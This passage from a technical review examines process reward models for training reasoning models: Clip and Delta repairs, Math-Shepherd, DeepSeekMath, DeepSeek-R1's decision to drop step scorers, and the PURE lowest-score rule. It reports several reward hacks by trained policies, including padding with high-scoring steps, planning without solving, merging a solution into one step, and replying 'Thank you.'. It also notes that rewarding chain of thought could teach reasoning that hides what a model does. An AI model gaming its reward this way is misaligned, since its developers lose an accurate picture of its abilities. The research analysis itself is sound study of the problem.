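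Other researchers have since applied potential-based shaping to reasoning. *SHAPE* (2026) combines it with a length-dependent discount to discourage long passages without progress. For instance, with a potential of 0.8 and a discount of 0.95, a step that leaves the potential unchanged lowers the reward by 0.04. A later section covers such rewards for progress. The guarantee of potential-based shaping does not fully carry over to language models. *TACO* uses GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group, and its potential only approximates the true value of a state, so it presents the theory as an argument for soundness and not as an end-to-end guarantee.

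### How much the repairs gained

The full results for the small model on MATH were as follows.

| Reward in training | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampling accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Outcome reward alone | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With raw step scores (after epoch 1) | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| With standardised step scores (after epoch 5) | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
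| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Both repairs clearly prevented the collapse, by a margin of nearly 20 points. The evidence that the repaired step scores improve on the outcome reward alone is much weaker. The best greedy result is 0.86 points higher, or 43 of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set. Clip alone was slightly worse than the outcome reward, and Delta alone was 0.10 points better. Gao and colleagues got almost the same improvement as Delta by keeping the outcome reward alone and changing the batches to 2,048 questions with four solutions each, which reached 30.66%. They give one figure per setting and no spread across repeated runs, so differences of this size could be chance.

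They then compared the outcome reward alone with the Clip and Delta combination on five more models, which makes the comparison more informative.

| Model | Greedy: outcome reward alone | Greedy: with Clip and Delta | Sampling: outcome reward alone | Sampling: with Clip and Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 30.58 | 31.44 | 27.05 | 28.20 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 70.26 | 70.94 | 66.29 | 68.13 |
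| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.34 | 76.78 | 74.22 | 74.63 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.14 | 60.54 | 56.39 | 58.17 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 76.42 | 76.00 | 73.12 | 74.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.16 | 83.38 | 79.95 | 81.22 |

Greedy accuracy rose on five models and fell on Qwen2-Math-7B, with an average gain of about 0.4 points. On the strongest model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gain was 0.22 points, or 11 problems, and the final 83.38% was barely above the 83.30% it had scored before training. The sampling results are better evidence. Accuracy with sampling rose on all six models, by 1.2 points on average. If the step scores made no difference, the chance of all six rising would be 1 in 64.

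Results on GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, were similar. Gao and colleagues found that greedy accuracy rose by 0.15 to 1.44 points on five models and fell by 0.08 points on Qwen2-7B.

They also measured how often at least one of 16 attempts at a MATH problem was right, which is a rough guide to the upper limit of what a model can solve. Adding the step scores changed this rate by less than half a point on every model. The rate was unchanged on Qwen2-1.5B and slightly lower on Qwen2-7B (83.22% against 83.40%), although the paper describes the improvement as consistent on every measure apart from the one greedy result. Together with the sampling results, this suggests that the step scores made the models somewhat more reliable on problems they could already solve, but did little to help them solve others.

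These are small models from 2024, and the scorer learned from labels that do not distinguish correct steps from wrong steps that are recoverable. Gao and colleagues expect stronger reward models to help more, but they did not test this.

All of these figures also measure final answers. Gao and colleagues did not check whether wrong steps became rarer in solutions with right answers, although reducing these errors was the main reason for wanting step rewards. At their weights, there is little reason to expect a large effect. In the pens problem from the previous section, the flawed positive contains the line 4 × 12 = 46. Suppose an accurate scorer gives this line 0.1 and the correct line 0.9. Under Delta, the wrong line has a return of 5.1 in the flawed positive, against an average of 2.9 at that position across the eight solutions. Its advantage is +2.2, so training still reinforces it, though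 less than it reinforces the correct line in the clean solutions (+3.0). The other error, 46 − 15 = 33, is in the final step, where Delta gives no step reward and the scorer therefore has no influence.

The baseball-card solution that Gao and colleagues used as their correct example has a flaw of this kind. It calculates that half of the 220 cards is 110, 110 cards remain, and each of the five brothers gets 22. It then gives the number of cards Tom saves as 5 × 22 = 110. That product is the brothers' share, and it matches Tom's only because he keeps exactly half.

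## Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

DeepSeek's researchers helped develop process reward models. They worked on an early method for labelling steps automatically, and in February 2024 they reported that step scores trained a policy better than a single score per solution. By January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it had given up on process reward models for large-scale training. It published its reasons but few of the supporting results, so most of the evidence for testing those reasons comes from other work.

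### Training on automatic step labels

In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Peiyi Wang, Zhihong Shao and colleagues tested whether a policy could learn from step scores that needed no human labelling. Wang did the work as an intern at DeepSeek, where three of the other authors were employees. They gave hard labels to the steps of about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, using eight continuations per step from a 7-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues later found that the resulting scorer, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, missed most errors in solutions with right answers.

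The researchers then trained two small models with PPO, giving a reward at the end of each step instead of one reward at the end of the solution. For comparison, they trained the same models with an outcome reward model and by having them imitate sampled solutions that had correct answers. The table gives accuracy with greedy decoding, in per cent.

| Training of the policy | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
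|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Imitation of solutions with right answers | 68.5 | 19.9 | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| PPO with an outcome reward model | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO with step scores | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

Step scores gave the best result in all four columns, beating the outcome reward model by 0.8 to 2.4 points. But the table has no PPO run that used a program to check the final answer, although the researchers had the reference answers. Gao and colleagues later found that an outcome reward model added nothing once such a check was in place, so beating one is not a demanding test. The comparison supports replacing a learned prediction of success with step scores, but it doesn't show whether they add anything to an outcome reward.

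The researchers also limited each training sequence to 512 tokens, which left the policies little room to pad their solutions. This may explain why accuracy rose here, while the policy that Gao and colleagues trained on raw step scores collapsed.

Before DeepSeek complained about having to retrain the scorer, *Math-Shepherd* had reported a result that pointed to the same problem. The researchers had the scorer pick the best of 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. When the solutions came from the original Mistral model, the scorer's picks were right on 37.3% of problems, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. When they came from the model after it had been trained with the scorer, the picks were right on 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for voting. The researchers concluded that the scorer was no longer strong enough to supervise the improved model, and they suggested repeated rounds of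 training.

Some of the decline might also come from a policy learning to make mistakes that the scorer it was trained against cannot detect. The outcome reward model, which was not used to train this policy, went from 1.3 points ahead of voting to 1.0 behind, a drop of 2.3 points, while the step scorer dropped by 3.4. On GSM8K the two drops were almost equal (2.1 and 2.2 points). Most of the decline therefore seems to come from scorers falling behind a better policy, and only a little from the policy gaming the scorer it was trained against.

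To check the automatic labels, the researchers marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. The labels were 86% accurate when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote four continuations per step, but the training data came from a 7-billion-parameter model writing eight. Accuracy fell as the number of continuations rose beyond four, which the researchers attributed to wrong steps being labelled correct. Under the formula for hard labels given earlier, a wrong step from which the model recovers one time in ten is labelled correct 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% of the time with eight.

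### Standardised sums in DeepSeekMath

Shao and Wang are also listed first on *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO. DeepSeek wanted to avoid the extra computation of PPO's learned baseline, which usually requires a second model about as large as the policy. In DeepSeek's main run, GRPO instead compared 64 solutions for each problem with one another.

DeepSeek tried two kinds of reward with this algorithm. Under outcome supervision, a reward model gives each solution one score. Training standardises these scores within the group and uses the result as the advantage of every token in the solution. Under process supervision, a process reward model scores every step. Training pools all the step scores in the group and calculates their average m and standard deviation σ. In a solution of K steps, the advantage of step k is then

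(sₖ − m)/σ + (sₖ₊₁ − m)/σ + … + (s_K − m)/σ

This is the sum of the standardised scores from step k to the end, with no separate reward for the right answer.

Suppose a group has two solutions with three steps each, and the steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 in the first and 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 in the second. The six scores have an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.28, so 0.9 normalizes to +0.71 and 0.3 to −1.41.

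| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solution: score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First solution: advantage | +2.12 | +1.41 | +0.71 |
| Second solution: score | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Second solution: advantage | −2.12 | −2.83 | −1.41 |

Both solutions open with a step that scores 0.9, but training encourages that step in one and discourages it in the other because of the steps that follow. In the first solution, the opening step gets three times the advantage of the last step, even though they have the same score.

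Adding high-scoring steps also raises a solution's advantage. If the first solution had a fourth step that scored 0.9, its opening step would have an advantage of +2.53 instead of +2.12. GRPO weakens this effect by averaging over the tokens in a solution, but with steps of equal length, the average advantage would still rise from 1.41 to 1.58. When further steps are likely to score low, stopping early raises the advantage instead. Without its last step, the second solution would have an advantage of −1.5 at the opening step instead of −2.12. Gao and colleagues later found that training with standardised scores and PPO was unstable.

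DeepSeek compared step scores with final-answer rewards on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and found that step scores did better on both GSM8K and MATH. It published this result as training curves and gave no figures for the gap in the text. As in *Math-Shepherd*, both rewards came from learned models.

Another run in the same comparison, called online rejection sampling, checked final answers and trained the policy on those of its current solutions that had the right one. GRPO with the outcome reward model beat it, which DeepSeek attributed to GRPO varying the size of the reward and penalising wrong solutions. But the runs differ both in where the reward comes from and in whether wrong solutions are penalised, so the result does not show that a learned reward is better than a check. The comparison did not include GRPO with an automatic check, the combination DeepSeek later chose for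 R1.

The main 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. DeepSeek built its reward model's training data with the *Math-Shepherd* method but does not specify whether the policy received step scores or a single score in this run. In a separate experiment, the researchers retrained the reward model on the policy's new solutions, mixed with 10% of the older data. Accuracy improved further, mostly in the first of two rounds.

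At this point DeepSeek still planned to pursue step scores, and its researchers named building good process reward models efficiently as one of three important directions for work on rewards. They also cautioned that even PRM800K contains about 20% wrong annotations, a figure they took from a comment on the dataset's GitHub page. In their view, existing algorithms depended completely on the reward, although nobody could guarantee that it was reliable on very complex tasks.

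### What DeepSeek reported about R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published the work that September. In the first stage of the project, DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with GRPO, starting from its large general model DeepSeek-V3, and used programs to check the answer and format of each solution. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, quotes DeepSeek as saying that it used no learned reward model at this stage because such a model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning.

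DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one small step.
- It is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be too poor, and human labelling does not scale up.
- A learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the training process.

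DeepSeek still considered process reward models good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search through possible continuations. But it concluded from its own large-scale reinforcement learning experiments that their advantages were small compared with the extra computation they required. It added that its failed attempts do not mean the approach cannot produce effective reasoning models.

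DeepSeek published almost nothing that would let others check this judgement about benefits and drawbacks. Its account of the failed attempt does not describe the scorer or how the step scores entered the reward. It includes no comparison of otherwise identical runs with and without the scorer (an ablation), and no example of a solution that exploited the scorer. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless cites DeepSeek as having demonstrated that process reward models brought no significant gains in complex reasoning, when it would be more accurate to say that DeepSeek reported this.

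The timing of the failed attempts adds to the uncertainty. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* points out that DeepSeek places them only in the early stages of the project. At that point, DeepSeek was also experimenting with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning consistently failed to improve their results on AIME, an American mathematics competition. These models tended to repeat themselves as their solutions got longer. Clear gains came only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. DeepSeek does not specify which models it used to test step scores. If it used the small ones, the failure may reveal little about step scores, because training on final answers did not work on those models either.

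### Dividing reasoning into steps

Steps are hard to define, especially in the kind of reasoning R1 was meant to produce. The solutions in *Math-Shepherd* were short and orderly, whereas a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens in which it tries an approach, backtracks and starts again.

In the pens problem, such a model might write "4 × 12 = 46", then "No, 4 × 12 = 48", and continue correctly. If the two lines are separate steps with scores of 0.1 and 0.9, they add 1.0 to a raw sum, while writing 48 straight away would add only 0.9. The sum therefore rewards making and correcting a mistake slightly more than getting the answer right the first time. If both lines form one step, its score depends on whether a corrected mistake still counts as a mistake. An outcome reward avoids this problem because it scores both solutions the same.

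In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) tried several solutions to this problem and reported that none worked. Their tasks require a model to draw a conclusion from given premises or recognise that the premises are insufficient. In one task, the model receives a list of statements comparing the prices of restaurant dishes and must work out the price of one dish. The researchers removed a necessary statement from half of the problems, so the right answer to those is "Unknown".

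The experiments split the reasoning into steps at the ends of sentences, at line breaks or at explicit tags. Step rewards came from a language model acting as judge, from rules that compared intermediate values with the true ones, or from measures of the policy's uncertainty. Some designs applied the outcome reward only to the answer and the process reward only to the reasoning, while others combined the two in a weighted sum. No design gave the policy a useful signal on the three small Qwen models (0.6 to 3 billion parameters) and two tasks tested. A reward that looked plausible for one task also differed substantially from one that suited the other.

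This is limited independent support for DeepSeek's complaint. The researchers describe these attempts in a short appendix without figures, and their list does not include a trained process reward model. Training on final answers alone also failed on the price problems. All three models came to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right in exactly half of the cases. Adding a correct worked solution to every group of attempts helped, raising accuracy to as much as 99.3%, and so did starting with easier problems. The models apparently needed examples of success before any reward could guide them.

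The failure of the rules that compared intermediate values is the most informative result. On the price problems, such a rule can check a step against the true value, so it should make far fewer mistakes than a learned scorer. If these rules did not help, inaccurate scores cannot be the only obstacle. Without figures or training curves, readers cannot tell whether the policy did not respond to these rewards, exploited them, or never wrote enough correct steps to earn them.

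### Judging whether a step is correct

DeepSeek's doubts about judging steps fit the evidence at the time, since scorers trained on automatic labels missed many errors. But R1 itself judged steps well when Feng and colleagues tested it and other models on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step.

| Model | Type | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning model, prompted to judge | 83.7 |
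| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning model, prompted to judge | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Trained step scorer | 78.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Model trained to imitate R1, prompted to judge | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Trained step scorer | 73.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Model trained to imitate R1, prompted to judge | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | General model, prompted to judge | 49.3 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Trained step scorer | 31.5 |

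QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, beat a dedicated scorer with more than twice as many parameters, so size alone cannot explain the result. Feng and colleagues conclude that training on final answers also teaches a model to judge steps, and that process reward models may be unnecessary. But among the smaller models, the 7-billion-parameter scorer beat the R1 imitation of the same size by 20 points, so a developer who needs a small, fast judge would still have been better off training a dedicated scorer.

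The researchers offer further evidence that solving problems and judging solutions are linked. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with no step labels, and its ability to find errors rose along with its accuracy. On GSM8K and MATH, the error-finding score rose sharply within the first 80 training steps, faster than accuracy did. The run began with a base model not trained to follow instructions, so some of that early rise may come from learning to give its verdict in the right format.

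They also compared each model's judgements on problems it could and could not solve. From their counts, R1 judged correctly on 82% of the problems it solved and 69% of those it did not, while Qwen2.5-32B did so on 73% and 31%. The researchers treat this as evidence of an intrinsic connection between solving and judging. Difficulty could explain part of the gap, since an easy problem is easier both to solve and to judge, and a test that pools easy and hard problems cannot separate the two explanations.

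Calling these models products of outcome training also oversimplifies how they were trained. DeepSeek says it trained R1 in several stages, including supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates selected examples. Only R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and it is not among the models tested.

Even a strong judge makes many mistakes on hard problems. On the hardest of ProcessBench's four sets, R1 missed or misplaced the first error in 28.3% of flawed solutions and reported errors in 19.1% of correct ones. A reward based on its judgments would have included these mistakes. Feng and colleagues found a related weakness when they let models choose among their own solutions. On hard problems, fewer than 10% of the solutions a model accepted were correct.

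That last figure may be less bad than it sounds, because right solutions to such problems are rare. Suppose that 2 of 64 attempts are right, and the judge accepts both of them and 30% of the wrong ones. It rejects 43 of the 62 wrong solutions, but only 2 of the 21 it accepts are right. Such a judge still helps in choosing a final answer, and the researchers found that models consistently gained from ranking their own solutions. Using it for training is riskier, because most of the accepted solutions would be wrong and the policy would learn from them.

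The same experiments cast doubt on the use DeepSeek still saw for process reward models. Feng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B to pick the best of 8 to 64 solutions that R1 and QwQ-32B wrote for competition problems. This selection method brought little or no benefit and often did worse than majority voting. The result extends the pattern in *Math-Shepherd*, where the scorer lost its advantage on MATH once the policy improved.

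### Hacking and the cost of a new scorer

DeepSeek bases its claim that hacking is inevitable on 2022 research by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (not the Gao whose padding experiment the previous section described). They trained policies against reward models that score a whole response, and found that quality first rose and then fell as training continued to push the score up. This supports the general worry about learned rewards, but it isn't evidence about step scores in particular, and it doesn't rule out stopping training before quality starts to fall.

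DeepSeek's wording also varies. In explaining the design of R1-Zero, it wrote that a learned reward model "may" suffer from hacking, but in explaining why it had dropped process reward models, it wrote that hacking follows "inevitably". The weaker wording fits the published experiments better. The collapse under raw step scores shows how quickly hacking can begin, but in the same study the Clip and Delta repairs prevented it, and *Math-Shepherd* and *DeepSeekMath* both reported gains. But all of those runs used small models and short solutions. R1's training gave a policy much more opportunity to find a scorer's weaknesses, and DeepSeek has published no results for step scores at that scale.

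The computation needed for retraining is easier to estimate, at least when the labels come from sampled continuations. Suppose a solution has n equal steps and the labelling model writes eight continuations from each, all about as long as the rest of the solution. The model then has to write about 4(n − 1) times the length of the solution, which is 20 times for a six-step solution. If a reasoning model writes a 10,000-token solution with 100 steps, the factor is 396, so labelling that one solution takes about 4 million tokens. A developer who retrains the scorer repeatedly has to do this labelling again for each new batch of solutions.

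Having a language model judge the steps directly takes much less compute, since the model reads the solution once and writes its verdicts. R1 made this option more attractive because it judged steps better than earlier scorers. This weakens the objection that step rewards take too much compute, although DeepSeek would still have had to run a large second model throughout training.

DeepSeek had less reason to accept these drawbacks if step scores helped little. The usual argument for step scores is that they make credit assignment easier. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible solutions, learning from outcome rewards is statistically no harder than learning from process rewards, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. With hundreds of steps, those factors can still be large in practice.

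DeepSeek's reasons also concern performance and resources. They don't address how often R1 produces flawed positives, which are right answers reached through wrong steps. A developer could accept all of these reasons and still want step scores to make the reasoning more reliable.

### What other developers have decided

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, made a similar choice at the same time. In January 2025 it described a simple training framework for its Kimi k1.5 model that used no process reward models, learned value functions, or Monte Carlo tree search, a method for exploring many possible continuations. This shows that a competitive reasoning model did not need step scores, but Moonshot did not report trying them and finding that they failed.

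The Qwen team trained some of the best open step scorers of the period, including the two in the table above. Yet Feng and colleagues list the team's QwQ-32B, along with R1, Kimi k1.5 and the open project Open-Reasoner-Zero, among models that reached leading results without process-level supervision. Feng and colleagues are outside researchers, so their description is weaker evidence of the team's decision than a statement from the team.

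DeepSeek later stopped using conventional reward models on other tasks too, though it still used a learned judge. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it again used GRPO, with rule-based checks or test cases where a task is easy to verify. For other tasks, developers usually train a reward model that outputs a single number. DeepSeek says it instead uses the policy as the judge, guided by rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust but gives no measurements with that claim.

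This description does not mention process reward models, so it neither confirms nor reverses the decision about R1. It does show that DeepSeek accepts a learned reward where no automatic check exists. R1's later training had already used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety on general tasks. After R1 but before this description, DeepSeek also returned to judging mathematical reasoning with DeepSeekMath-V2, which grades whole proofs and is covered in a later section.

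OpenAI restricts rewards on reasoning for a different reason: to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring. In "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training" (September 2026), it states that during training its graders do not see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Rewarding that reasoning directly could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well but hides what the model is doing. A process reward model has to read the steps it scores, so this policy rules out using one on the chain of thought, however accurate it is. The policy would still allow a grader to score the steps of the solution presented to the user.

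## Counting only the worst step

DeepSeek treated reward hacking as an unavoidable result of training against a learned scorer. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, April 2025) blamed it mainly on summing the step scores during training. The paper pointed out that researchers who rank finished solutions usually judge each one by its lowest step score, whereas reinforcement learning normally sums the scores. Its method, PURE (Process Supervised Reinforcement Learning), uses the lowest score in training as well. This made training much more stable than summing did, but policies still hacked the scores.

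### How the rule assigns credit

Under PURE, a solution's value is its lowest step score. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that score as its return, because the earlier steps led to the worst one. Steps after it get no credit, because they do not change the lowest score.

Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, −0.6 and 0.8. (PURE's scorer gives negative scores to steps it considers wrong.)

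| | Step 1 | Step 2 (wrong) | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step score | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Return with summed scores | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Return with the lowest score | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

With summed scores, the wrong step has a positive return of 0.2 because the next step's score outweighs its own. Training encourages the step if this return exceeds the baseline, and PURE's baseline for step scores is usually small. It averages the token returns in the other solutions to the same problem, but divides by the maximum length of 8,192 tokens instead of their actual length. If the other solutions have 500 tokens each and an average return of 0.8, the baseline is about 0.05. The wrong step then has a positive advantage of about 0.15, so summing would make it more likely. With the lowest score and the same baseline, its advantage is −0.65.

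Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to rank solutions, which also penalises a single bad step. In their first write-up of PURE, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for not using the product in training. The product cannot handle negative scores, since two wrong steps at −0.6 would multiply to +0.36. It also shrinks toward zero in long solutions. Fifty steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.08.

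Length normalisation, which averages the step scores, lets good steps dilute a bad one. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compared rewarding the average score with rewarding the lowest score on medical exam questions, with everything else the same. The average-score reward rose close to its maximum of 1.0 while accuracy fell to 0.9 points below the untrained model's. With the lowest-score reward, accuracy improved and stayed above the untrained model's. In mathematics, *ScalePRM* found that policies exploited its partly averaged reward by splitting simple operations into many small steps. That reward gave the lowest accuracy of the designs tested.

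### Turning scores into a near-minimum

PURE puts the rule into existing training code by changing the step scores and leaving everything after that as it was. For a solution with scores s₁ to sₙ, the new score of step i is

sᵢ × exp(−sᵢ/T) / (exp(−s₁/T) + … + exp(−sₙ/T))

This method multiplies each score by a weight. The weights are a softmax of the negated scores, so they add up to 1 and lower scores get larger weights. The temperature T controls how much of the weight goes to the lowest score. Training then sums the weighted scores in the usual way.

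The main experiments used a temperature of 0.1. At that temperature, the wrong step in the example above gets more than 99.99% of the weight. The new scores are almost exactly 0, −0.6 and 0, and summing them from each step onward gives −0.6, −0.6 and 0, which matches the rule. At a temperature of 1, the sums would be −0.14, −0.27 and +0.13, which are much further from the rule's values.

Even at 0.1, the approximation is loose when all the scores are similar. A sound solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a total of 0.84 instead of the minimum, 0.8, and adding ten padding steps that score 0.95 each raises it to 0.90. Padding therefore still earns a little reward, though the same ten steps would add 9.5 to an ordinary sum. Padding cannot offset an error that the scorer has caught, since adding the ten steps to the solution with the −0.6 step changes its total by less than 0.001.

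Cheng and colleagues compared three temperatures on Qwen2.5-7B, a general model. The average over five benchmarks was 45.6% at 0.1 and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1. But these results probably contain a mistake. The test was meant to combine step scores with the outcome reward, but on every benchmark the figures for 0.1 are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for step scores alone.

The rule makes short solutions safer, much as Clip does, because adding a step can lower a solution's lowest score but never raise it. If each step has a 5% chance of a bad score, a ten-step solution avoids bad scores only about 60% of the time, compared with 95% for a one-step solution. The rule also gives no reward for finishing, so a policy that writes one sound opening step and stops keeps that step's high score.

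### What the experiments found

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to score steps, using the human labels in PRM800K. The resulting scorer reached 57.5 on ProcessBench, one point above the Qwen team's scorer trained on the same dataset but well below the later Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

The policies trained on about 8,000 MATH problems from the upper three of five difficulty levels, writing eight solutions to each. Some runs used only the outcome reward, which was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and others used only step scores. The combined runs used step scores on every problem and added the outcome reward on about 800 problems for which the researchers supplied answers. This setup tests whether step scores can provide most of the training signal when few problems come with answers.

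With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, both with and without the 800 answers. By step 80, the average score on the five benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model. In one of these runs, the total step reward had risen by training step 300 while the rate of right answers had fallen to almost zero, according to *Logs of PURE*, the team's published training records.

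The table shows results for the lowest-score rule and for the outcome reward alone. The rows for 80 and 8,000 answers come from the logs. The last column leaves out AMC23, a small set of problems from an American mathematics competition.

| Reward in training | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME24 | AMC23 | Average | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.8 | 29.8 | 35.1 | 13.3 | 47.5 | 39.5 | 37.5 |
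| Outcome reward alone | 79.4 | 36.8 | 41.8 | 23.3 | 60.0 | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Step scores alone | 81.8 | 38.2 | 44.7 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| Step scores and 80 answers | 82.8 | 37.1 | 43.1 | 13.3 | 65.0 | 48.3 | 44.1 |
| Step scores and 800 answers | 82.6 | 37.1 | 44.1 | 20.0 | 82.5 | 53.3 | 46.0 |
| Step scores and 8,000 answers | 81.4 | 38.6 | 45.5 | 16.7 | 72.5 | 50.9 | 45.6 |

The combined run with 800 answers did best. Its average across the five benchmarks was 5 points higher than with the outcome reward alone, but 4.5 of those points came from AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. AMC23 has 40 problems, so that rise amounts to nine more right answers.

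Judging from the logs, this score seems to have been partly luck. The runs with 80 and 8,000 answers reached 65.0% and 72.5% on AMC23, and a further run with 8,000 answers among 80,000 problems reached 67.5%. If a moderate number of answers were better than many, the advantage should also appear on the other benchmarks, but the runs with 800 and 8,000 answers differ by only 0.4 points there. According to the logs, more answers do not always lead to better results. With one run per setting, a safer conclusion is that the differences are too small to rank the settings.

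Cheng and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the best one from each run. Choosing the best of up to ten checkpoints tends to inflate every result, and it particularly helps a run that later collapses. The run trained on step scores alone collapsed at step 270, so its 49.3% comes from a checkpoint saved before then. A developer without known answers would have struggled to find that checkpoint, because the step reward kept rising as accuracy fell.

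The results on two other models are better evidence for combining the rewards. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 47.6% with both rewards and 43.8% with the outcome reward alone. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the averages were 43.3% and 40.6%. AMC23 contributed one point of the first gain and none of the second. Step scores alone came within two points of the outcome reward on both models, slightly lower on the smaller model and higher on the larger one.

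Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), an outside team, used PURE for comparison in *Linking Process to Outcome*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a different set of about 57,000 problems. On the same five benchmarks, PURE averaged 51.4% with the outcome reward and 48.0% with step scores alone, while the outcome reward alone averaged 49.1%. On AMC23, PURE scored 70.0% both with and without the outcome reward. This supports a gain from combining the rewards, but the gain was about two points instead of five, and step scores alone did slightly worse than the outcome reward alone.

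The lowest-score rule also seems to matter less when many problems have answers. In *Logs of PURE*, training with summed scores was stable once all 8,000 problems had answers, and the average reached 51.2%, slightly above the 50.9% for the lowest-score rule with the same number of answers. But Gao and colleagues also had answers for every problem, and their policy still collapsed. One possible reason is that PURE's scorer can give a bad step a negative score, whereas theirs could not.

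The paper also claims that step scores speed up learning, and that runs using them reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps. The NeurIPS version, which lists the authors in a different order (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), drops this claim from its abstract. The April version also reports an average of 48.9% for a model trained with PRIME, a method covered in the next section.

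### Three hacks and their causes

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their policies hacked the step scores. When the scores were summed, a policy learned to plan without solving. Asked for the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, it wrote seven steps, each with a heading, about which identities to use. The last was headed "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value", but the policy never computed anything.

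A solution from training shows how summing causes this. The problem was to rotate one complex number around another, and the policy wrote three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. With summed scores and no baseline, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. All six solution steps had negative returns, including two that the scorer rated as correct, because the scores of later wrong steps outweighed their own. Training on this solution makes the policy more likely to plan and less likely to attempt the calculation. Under the lowest-score rule (at a temperature of 1), all nine steps had negative returns, and the first wrong step had the lowest.

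Counting only the worst step removes the large reward for planning in solutions that go wrong later. It still rewards a model for writing a plan and then stopping, because if the plan has no errors, its lowest step score is still high.

A second hack appeared when the researchers tried a different baseline, the average reward per step in the other solutions. Training subtracted this baseline once for every step of the solution. Suppose the other solutions each have four steps and are worth 0.8, so the average per step is 0.2. Three new solutions, also worth 0.8, would then have the following advantages at their first step.

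| Steps in the solution | Value | Total subtracted | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 |

When step scores are equal, the solution with the fewest steps gets the highest reward. The software started a new step at every blank line, so the policy learned to leave out blank lines and write its whole solution as one step. The scorer then gave the entire solution a single score, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps.

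In the paper's example of this hack, the problem is to find the median QM of a triangle in which PQ and QR are 34 and PR is 32. The policy placed the corners at coordinates that do not fit these lengths and answered √545, or about 23.3, instead of 30. PURE avoids this hack with the baseline described earlier, which divides by a fixed number of tokens and so does not depend on how many steps a solution has.

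The third hack ended every run that used only step scores. The policy stopped addressing the problem and wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues trace this to the scorer rating each step without any information about what comes next. "Thank you." is not a mathematical error, and a correct solution could still follow it, so it gets a high score even though the reply ends there.

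This happened at step 270 in the run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after about ten times as many steps as the collapse with summed scores. Cheng and colleagues consider it inevitable when training relies only on scorers of this type. To prevent it, they added answers for about a tenth of the problems, which kept their combined run on this model stable. They also suggest scorers that write out an assessment before giving a score.

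### The same code with other scorers

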